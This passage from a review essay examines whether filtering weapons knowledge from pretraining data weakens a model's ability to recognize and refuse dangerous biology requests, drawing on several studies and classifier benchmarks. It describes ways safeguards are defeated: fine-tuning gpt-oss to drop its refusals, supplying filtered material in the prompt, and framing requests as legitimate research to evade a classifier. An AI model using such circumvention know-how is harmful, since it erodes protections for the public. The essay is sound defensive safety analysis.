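| Web text scored as at all unsafe, by Maini and colleagues | Not tested | More compliance after later fine-tuning |
| Medicine, by Rathi and Radford | Large loss | Poor selectivity in one version of the test, slightly fewer correct refusals in the other |
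| Biological threats, by O'Brien and colleagues | Large loss | Not tested |
| Four kinds of weapons, by Chen and colleagues | Moderate loss | Not tested |

The medicine result is the closest available evidence on the two empty cells, and it is not encouraging. Token removal made refusals easier to teach, but both weapons experiments removed whole documents. The biology filter also left many of the field's words in the corpus because it acted only on documents with at least two listed terms, so an article that mentioned filoviruses but no other listed term stayed in. If refusals were easier to teach in the medicine experiments because the words were unfamiliar, a biology-filtered model would probably get less of that benefit.

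A limited search found no later study that tested the biology-filtered models on refusals or on classifying dangerous requests. This is surprising, because O'Brien and colleagues released the models, and refusal training would cost very little compared with their $476,000 contract for all the pretraining runs. A researcher could give the filtered and unfiltered models the same chat training, teach them to refuse dangerous biology questions while answering harmless ones, and compare the results on new questions of both kinds.

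*BioTIER* (2026) presents a test of how models respond to dangerous and harmless biology questions. Across 52 leading models, compliance rates on the dangerous questions varied by more than 90 percentage points, and most models answered the large majority of the harmless ones. Models that refused more often in dangerous areas did not necessarily refuse more biology questions in general. The results can't isolate the effect of a filter because these were finished commercial and public models whose training differed in many ways. Running the test on O'Brien and colleagues' models could isolate that effect.

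### Circuit breaking on filtered models

The best indirect evidence on recognition comes from O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to combine circuit breaking with filtering. Circuit breaking adds a small set of trainable weights to several layers of a model. If h is the model's activation before this training and h′ its activation afterwards, the training has two aims:

- for harmless text, keep h′ close to h;
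- for dangerous text, make h′ perpendicular to h, so that h′ · h = 0.

The second aim is to scramble the activations that later layers would use to continue the dangerous text. To achieve both aims, the added weights have to respond differently to dangerous and harmless text. If a filtered model's activations were the same for a paper on viral transmission as for any other paper, circuit breaking would either fail or also damage the model's processing of harmless papers.

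O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them more resistant to two attacks and left their scores on general tests about the same. One attack put 16 example questions and answers in the prompt, and the other altered the model's activations directly. A model that had read very little about biological threats could therefore still learn, through circuit breaking, to treat text about them differently.

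This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a test of recognition. Circuit breaking supplies its own examples of dangerous text, so the model may have learned to recognize such text then rather than during pretraining. This may not matter much to a developer, since refusal training also supplies examples. It matters more when a request is unlike any of the examples and the model has to rely on what it already understood.

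The added weights may also respond to a text's topic rather than its danger. Vocabulary alone distinguishes papers on enhancing viruses from ordinary web text, so a model could scramble its activations for anything that reads like advanced virology, and a virologist with a harmless question would get nonsense. Small models with token filtering had a similar problem, struggling to tell one part of medicine from another. Circuit breaking also produces garbled text instead of a refusal, so it isn't evidence that a model would explain why it was declining or offer something safer.

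### Dangerous information in the prompt

A user can also give a filtered model the text that the filter removed. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the expert-selected papers, then tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but O'Brien and colleagues report that with it, these models scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

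The result is bad for safety, because a model that can search the web may find the information that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, since the user could have searched too. That is true if the user only needs to find a fact, but less convincing if the user needs help understanding a difficult paper, which is one of the things language models do best.

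The same result is mildly encouraging for recognition, because the filtered models evidently learned enough biology to pick out the right statement from an abstract on an unfamiliar subject. A model has little chance of recognizing that a passage is dangerous if it can't understand the passage, though understanding it doesn't guarantee recognition.

It is unclear how much understanding the test required. O'Brien and colleagues say they wanted questions that would be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Matching phrases might be enough to answer such questions. But they instructed Claude to write challenging, doctoral-level questions that would require deep understanding and solid background knowledge. The small remaining gap between the filtered and unfiltered models suggests that background knowledge still helped a little.

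Filtered models with circuit breaking did much worse on these questions even with the abstract in the prompt. This is the closest O'Brien and colleagues came to testing whether a filtered model can respond to danger in a prompt, and the combined defense worked. But they did not report a matching test with abstracts on harmless biology, so the models may have been unable to read biology papers of any kind. None of their models, including these, held up when the researchers fine-tuned them on the biology papers and then supplied the abstract.

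### Teaching false biology

Besides filtering out knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach models false information. They had Claude rewrite the expert-selected papers in two ways. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms so that the errors would look plausible to a non-expert. The other changed the text drastically and filled it with references to school-level cell biology. They added these documents to the annealing data of strongly filtered models.

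The false documents slightly slowed the models' recovery under fine-tuning when it was measured with multiple-choice questions. On most other measures, they had no effect or made matters worse. They often raised scores on WMDP-Bio, even though training on incorrect biology shouldn't, in theory, help a model answer biology questions correctly.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit weaknesses in the test. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced contradictory falsehoods, so the models never learned a consistent false account. If one paper says that a virus attacks the liver and another that it attacks the lungs, training on both doesn't favor either claim.

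If the first explanation is right, it complicates any attempt to restore recognition by adding safe text about weapons. A developer might add documents that explain why certain research is dangerous without giving technical details. The model's WMDP-Bio score could rise because the vocabulary had become familiar, even if the model had learned nothing useful to an attacker. A developer who looked only at that score would conclude that the documents had leaked dangerous knowledge and delete them.

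### Are knowledge and harmful behaviour different?

O'Brien and colleagues distinguished propensities from knowledge to explain why their filter worked even though Maini and colleagues' filter had apparently backfired and adding toxic text had made models easier to control. They hypothesized that exposure to harmful text may help a model resist a propensity, such as readiness to help with a crime, but that a filter can still keep it from learning precise facts found in a small share of documents.

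To test their hypothesis, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter chat models, one trained on raw data and one on filtered data. One attack fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful requests with harmful answers. Another put examples of such answers in the prompt. GPT-4o then graded answers to 250 new requests on whether they attempted to comply and how well they succeeded. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and, on average, substantially more vulnerable to examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues count this as evidence for their hypothesis but warn that the models were small.

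The experiment supports half of the hypothesis, that filtering out generally harmful text doesn't stop a model from complying. It can't establish that filtering out knowledge has a different effect, because the biology-filtered models differed in almost every other way too. They were four times as large and had no chat training. Most importantly, they were given a different kind of test. They succeeded if they got the answers wrong, while Maini and colleagues' model succeeded only if it didn't comply well with the request.

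The conclusion might change if the tests were swapped. A biology-filtered model with chat training might eagerly produce a page of nonsense when asked how to make a virus spread more easily. This would be a success for the filter on a knowledge test, but a failure on a test of whether the model tries to comply. Toxicity filters look much better on a test of what the model produces, since several experiments found that they considerably reduced toxic output. In the conference version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues state that filtering appears insufficient to suppress propensities such as producing toxic text. That claim therefore goes too far if "suppress" means "reduce".

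Rathi and Radford come closer to a fair comparison because they measured both knowledge and refusal in the same models. As the knowledge half of the hypothesis predicts, all three of their filters removed medical knowledge. But only one made refusals easier to teach, which the knowledge half doesn't predict, and refusal is a propensity even when the subject is technical. A developer who filters out virology still has to teach the model to decline virology questions, and a filter that successfully removes the knowledge may or may not make that harder.

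The assumption that facts come from a small share of documents also does not always hold. In the artificial world of invented drugs, the model inferred many of the filtered answers from related sentences. It is much easier for a filter to keep a model from learning an isolated fact than one the model can infer from what it is allowed to learn.

Knowledge filters may last longer simply because the material they remove is longer and harder to replace. Both kinds of filter fail when the prompt supplies what they removed. A few examples are enough to restore readiness to comply, and an attacker can write them in minutes. To restore a technical protocol, the attacker has to supply the protocol or something close to it. If this explanation is right, there need not be any deeper difference in how models learn facts and behaviour. It fits the attacks on both sets of models, but it doesn't show whether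 a filtered model can tell that a supplied protocol is dangerous.

Chen and colleagues suggest removing AI research papers that describe how a model could deceive its developers or cheat in training, in the hope of making models both less able and less inclined to do these things. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the filter should reduce ability more than inclination. *Alignment Pretraining* found that good examples improved models more than filtering alone, which is consistent with this but does not test it directly.

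### Larger and newer models

Both weapons experiments used models far weaker than today's best. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, while Llama 3.1 8B, a public model of similar size with much more training, scores 72%. Rathi and Radford's warning that filters may work less well on very capable models therefore applies here too.

Some recent work on scale studies models of proteins and genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the usual safeguard for such models. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. The 2026 study trains protein models of several sizes with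 different amounts of filtering and measures how much computation an attacker needs to restore the lost ability. The results can help settle how long a filter's protection lasts, but they can't show how filtering affects refusal, because these models process biological sequences and don't refuse requests.

A language model capable enough to infer a missing step in virology from the permitted literature can probably also infer why someone might misuse that step. Filtering would then do less to keep the model ignorant, but also less to harm its judgment. The harder case is a model that can follow a dangerous protocol in its prompt but hasn't learned enough to recognize what the protocol is for. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models may be in that position, but the tests don't show whether they are.

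## Where a model without weapons knowledge still has to refuse

A developer who filters out weapons knowledge might not mind if the model also gets worse at recognizing dangerous requests. EleutherAI argues that a model can't reveal what it never learned. If so, refusal matters only for models that have learned dangerous information.

This argument assumes the model has no other source for the missing knowledge, nobody could meet the request without that knowledge, and a wrong answer does no harm. Each assumption is reasonable for some requests and false for others.

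### Four cases

| | Recognizes the danger | Misses the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | Can refuse, though a jailbreak or further training may still extract the answer | Gives useful help |
| Lacks the knowledge | Can refuse, and there is little to extract | Tries to help and usually fails |

If two models both fail to recognize a dangerous request, the one without weapons knowledge is clearly safer. But if filtering weakens a model's ability to recognize such requests, the developer may be replacing a model that has the knowledge and refuses with one that lacks it and tries to help, and it is much less obvious which is safer.

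A model's lack of knowledge can prevent harm even when the model doesn't refuse. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, gave 32 models 631 requests to design toxic proteins. They counted refusals, then used prediction software to check whether each answer contained a plausible protein that was likely to be toxic. Ten models refused nothing, so they either missed the danger or ignored it. Of these, Ministral-3-8B produced no sequences that passed every check, while DeepSeek-V3 produced passing sequences for 24.4% of requests. The checks are only predictions, since nobody made the proteins.

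Refusal protected too. The five models that refused more than 90% of requests all had pass rates of 1.1% or less.

### Where ignorance does not protect

The simplest way around a filter is to paste the missing document into the prompt, which nearly closed the gap between O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models. A user who already has a laboratory protocol may want a model to translate it, adapt it to cheaper equipment or work out why the last attempt failed. Filtering leaves intact much of the skill a model needs for these tasks.

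A model with web search can find knowledge that filtering removed, even if the user doesn't supply it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with public weights that OpenAI pretrained on data filtered for hazardous biology, then trained to use a web browser, which also lets them find facts from after their training data ends. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, write that browsing substantially improved results on biological risk tests in OpenAI's earlier work. Search also makes harm harder to recognize, because the user's request may look innocent and the danger may appear only after the model has opened several pages. The model then has to notice that it should stop.

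Some dangerous requests need no specialized knowledge. Someone planning an attack might want a convincing letter from an invented company to a chemical supplier, which takes only ordinary business writing. To refuse, the model has to understand why the person wants the letter. Similarly, no weapons filter would remove the ability to write the ten cruel messages the pupil wanted. A capable model may also work out missing facts from permitted ones, as the models in the artificial world of invented drugs did.

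Finally, a model may answer a question even when it doesn't know the answer. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), gpt-oss-120b without a browser answered 16.8% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly and 78.2% incorrectly, leaving only about 5% unanswered. These questions were not about weapons, but the models without medical knowledge behaved in much the same way when asked about botulism.

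An incorrect recipe may waste a poisoner's time, which is arguably good, but it may also fill a block of flats with toxic gas.

### A worked example

Suppose an unfiltered model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, while a filtered one refuses 80% but gives a tenth as much help as the unfiltered model when it answers. These numbers are invented, and they assume that filtering makes refusals worse, although token removal improved refusals in the medicine experiments.

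Count a full answer as 1 unit of help. For a single attempt,

expected help = (share of requests answered) × (help per answer).

The unfiltered model answers 1% of harmful requests, so its expected harm is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The filtered model answers 20% of them, and its answers are a tenth as useful, so its expected harm is 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02, which is twice as high.

Now suppose the user makes a hundred independent attempts at the same question and keeps the best answer. The chance of getting at least one answer is

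1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634

from the unfiltered model, and practically 1 from the filtered model. Expected help is then 0.634 from the unfiltered model and 0.1 from the filtered one, so the filtered model is safer by a factor of about six. The ranking changes at the tenth attempt. A persistent user will eventually get past either model's refusals, and after that only the quality of the answer matters.

If the user supplies the missing information, the filtered model's answers become as useful as the unfiltered model's, and the unfiltered model is safer because it refuses more often. The chance of getting a harmful answer in one attempt is 0.01 with the unfiltered model and 0.20 with the filtered one. Over a hundred attempts, the chance of getting at least one rises to 0.634 with the unfiltered model and about 1 with the filtered one.

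The table adds some other assumptions.

| Situation | Help from unfiltered model | Help from filtered model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.010 | 0.020 | Unfiltered |
| 100 independent attempts at one question | 0.634 | 0.100 | Filtered |
| 100 attempts, but each model always makes the same decision | 0.010 | 0.020 | Unfiltered |
| 100 different questions, all useful | 1.000 | 2.000 | Unfiltered |
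| One attempt, user supplies the information | 0.010 | 0.200 | Unfiltered |
| 100 independent attempts, user supplies the information | 0.634 | 1.000 | Unfiltered |
| One attempt, partial answers are useless | 0.010 | 0.000 | Filtered |
| One attempt, user has removed all refusals | 1.000 | 0.100 | Filtered |

How much an attacker gains by retrying depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. A hundred attempts are little more likely to succeed than one if the model refuses because of something every rewording shares, but retrying helps if refusals depend on wording or chance. Real attackers probably face something in between.

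It also matters whether the help from separate answers adds up. A user who needs one secret gains nothing from hearing it twice, but a long project may need a hundred different answers, and then the model that answers more questions gives more help in total. But if a tenth of a protocol is as useless as none of it, the filtered model is safe until someone supplies the rest.

If a user had only one attempt and no outside information, the filtered model would be safer if it refused more than 90% of requests, or if its answers were less than a twentieth as useful. So we can't tell which model is safer from refusal rates alone. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) mentions Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. To interpret that figure, we would also need to know how useful its answers to the other 2% are and whether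 asking again after a refusal helps.

### Giving the job of recognition to another model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can have a separate classifier check requests and answers, so the answering model doesn't need to recognize every danger. In principle, the company could train the classifier on everything it filtered out of the answering model's data, because users only see the effect of the classifier's label.

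OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a system of this kind. For subjects such as biology, small, fast classifiers first flag content that might be related. They are tuned to miss very little, so they also flag a lot of harmless material. A slower model called Safety Reasoner then checks the flagged content against detailed written rules. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

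Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

A classifier that reads the whole conversation can catch a pasted protocol, a suspicious letter to a supplier or a confident false recipe. In the invented example, if a classifier stopped 90% of dangerous requests, the help a user gets from one attempt with a pasted document would fall from 0.20 to 0.02. This assumes the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the answering model's, which is optimistic because a good disguise may fool both.

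The classifier still needs knowledge of the subject. Quan and colleagues compared several classifiers by placing each one in front of the same models. Their own classifier, BioSafe-Guard, starts from a language model pretrained on biomedical papers. They fine-tuned both it and BERT-large, which had no biomedical pretraining, on the same 300 toxin-design requests and 300 harmless protein requests. The table gives the results with Gemini-3-Flash as the answering model. The last column is that model's score on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

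| Classifier | Toxin requests refused or blocked (%) | Harmless protein requests refused or blocked (%) | Biology score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 1.8 | 94.0 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 28.2 | 9.3 | 94.0 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 85.1 | 11.3 | 94.0 |
| BERT-large | 97.5 | 0.7 | 55.5 |
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9 | 1.0 | 93.2 |

BERT-large did almost as well as BioSafe-Guard on protein requests, which resembled its training examples, but it failed badly on ordinary biology questions. A classifier can lower the exam score only by blocking questions, so the drop from 94.0% to 55.5% implies that BERT-large blocked roughly 40% of them. It had apparently learned to recognize something like advanced biology, whereas BioSafe-Guard could distinguish toxin design from the rest of biology.

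Both classifiers had the same fine-tuning, so their different pretraining is the most likely explanation. This fits the finding that models with token filtering struggled to tell one part of medicine from another. Neither classifier's pretraining data was filtered for this experiment, but the result suggests that the classifier may still need knowledge that was removed from the answering model.

BioSafe-Guard also has limits. Its detection rate fell to 92.0% when requests posed as legitimate research.

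General classifiers can be good in one field and poor in another. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that a smaller version of ShieldGemma blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions. The larger version blocked a far smaller share of toxin requests. The paper also found that OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of the same harmful medical questions, though it blocked almost no harmless ones.

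Separate classifiers can also hinder legitimate research. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how well AI agents screen for biological threats, the AI companies' filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction of the runs reached the agents. The agents that did run missed many concealed threats.

### Public weights

Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home can leave out the classifier, because it is a separate program. OpenAI acknowledges that developers decide "how, if at all" to use the labels from its public classifier.

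The model's own refusals are not much harder to remove. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with rewards for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly 0% with no loss of general ability. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but people have removed refusals from many other public models for far less.

If an attacker retrains a model to stop refusing and runs it without a classifier, the remaining safeguard is the model's lack of weapons knowledge. A filter that weakens the model's ability to recognize harm does almost no further damage in this case, because the attacker would have removed the refusals anyway. But most people who download a model don't retrain it. A careless teenager or a company that builds a chatbot without a classifier still depends on the refusals the model came with.

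The filter must also keep the model from learning about weapons, and OpenAI's probably did not. Besides reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and did the same with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved. The two models then did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had no substantial effect.

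This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the large losses of knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' models, because the two experiments tested different things. Half of a dataset may be enough to learn from, and o4-mini may have had the same weapons filter as gpt-oss, in which case the comparison doesn't measure that filter's effect.

### A classifier built on filtered data

OpenAI has also fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a content classifier that reasons about how a written policy applies to a piece of text and gives a verdict. Its pretraining data was filtered to remove hazardous biology, so it might seem a good test of whether such filtering damages a model's ability to recognize harm.

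OpenAI published three measures of accuracy. For the first, the model judged each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every verdict was right. The other two are F1 scores on a 2022 moderation dataset and on ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot.

| Model | All policies correct (%) | 2022 moderation set, F1 (%) | ToxicChat, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
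| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

A score of 46.3% sounds worse than it is. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, but if there were five and the errors were independent, a model that got each verdict right 86% of the time would score about 46%.

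The fine-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard models did better than plain gpt-oss on all three measures, but OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, especially for complex risks. OpenAI also doesn't report how well the models classify weapons content. The report's "illicit/violent" category measures only whether gpt-oss-safeguard gives unsafe answers when used as a chatbot. The fine-tuning added no biological data, so the classifier's understanding of dangerous biology presumably comes mostly from gpt-oss.

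Two outside tests are similarly general and give no separate result for weapons. In *AprielGuard* (2025), researchers at the software company ServiceNow tested the 20-billion-parameter version on 11 public safety datasets, using a policy they wrote themselves. The model caught 86% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 14% of harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.89 for the best classifier tested. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists an average F1 of 80.9% for the same version on six English tests of harmful answers, with scores from 63.8% to 93.8%.

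A false-flag rate of 14% would be a serious problem for a classifier working alone. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a million requests would produce 860 correct flags and about 140,000 false ones. The classifier was also much weaker on ServiceNow's own test of AI agents that use tools, where it caught only 46% of unsafe cases. This weakness matters because tool use is one of the situations in which a model's lack of weapons knowledge protects least. ServiceNow was testing a competitor to its own classifier, which may have affected its choice of test.

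These results show that a model pretrained on data filtered for hazardous biology can become a competent general classifier, but not how the filter affected its performance. Measuring that would require a second gpt-oss, trained and fine-tuned the same way but without the filter. Comparing gpt-oss-safeguard with plain gpt-oss measures the effect of fine-tuning, since both had the same pretraining, while comparing gpt-oss-safeguard with gpt-5-thinking mixes differences in size, data and training. Most of the test content also concerns ordinary moderation, where a biology filter would probably do little harm.

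In Wallace and colleagues' tests, the released gpt-oss model scored zero on a set of questions about planning biological attacks because it refused to answer. A model pretrained on filtered data can therefore learn to refuse at least openly dangerous questions. But Quan and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b refused only 2.7% of toxin-design requests. 43.3% of the requests led to a sequence that passed every check, the second-highest share among the 32 models tested.

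The filter probably doesn't explain the low refusal rates, since none of the 17 models with public weights refused more than 5.9% of these requests. When the researchers added a general safety instruction to the prompt, gpt-oss-120b refused 94.3% of them, along with 18.2% of harmless protein requests. The model could evidently distinguish most of the dangerous requests from most of the harmless ones, but it didn't act on the difference without the instruction. For these requests, the problem looks more like a lack of refusal training than an inability to recognize harm.

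Comparing gpt-oss with an unfiltered version would still help interpret the 18.2%. If the unfiltered version, given the same instruction, refused as many toxin requests but fewer harmless ones, the filter would have reduced the model's ability to draw distinctions within biology. *BioTIER* would suit this comparison because its 542 prompts separate the most catastrophic material from other risky research and from related biology. OpenAI has not released an unfiltered version, so O'Brien and colleagues' models are the closest substitute.
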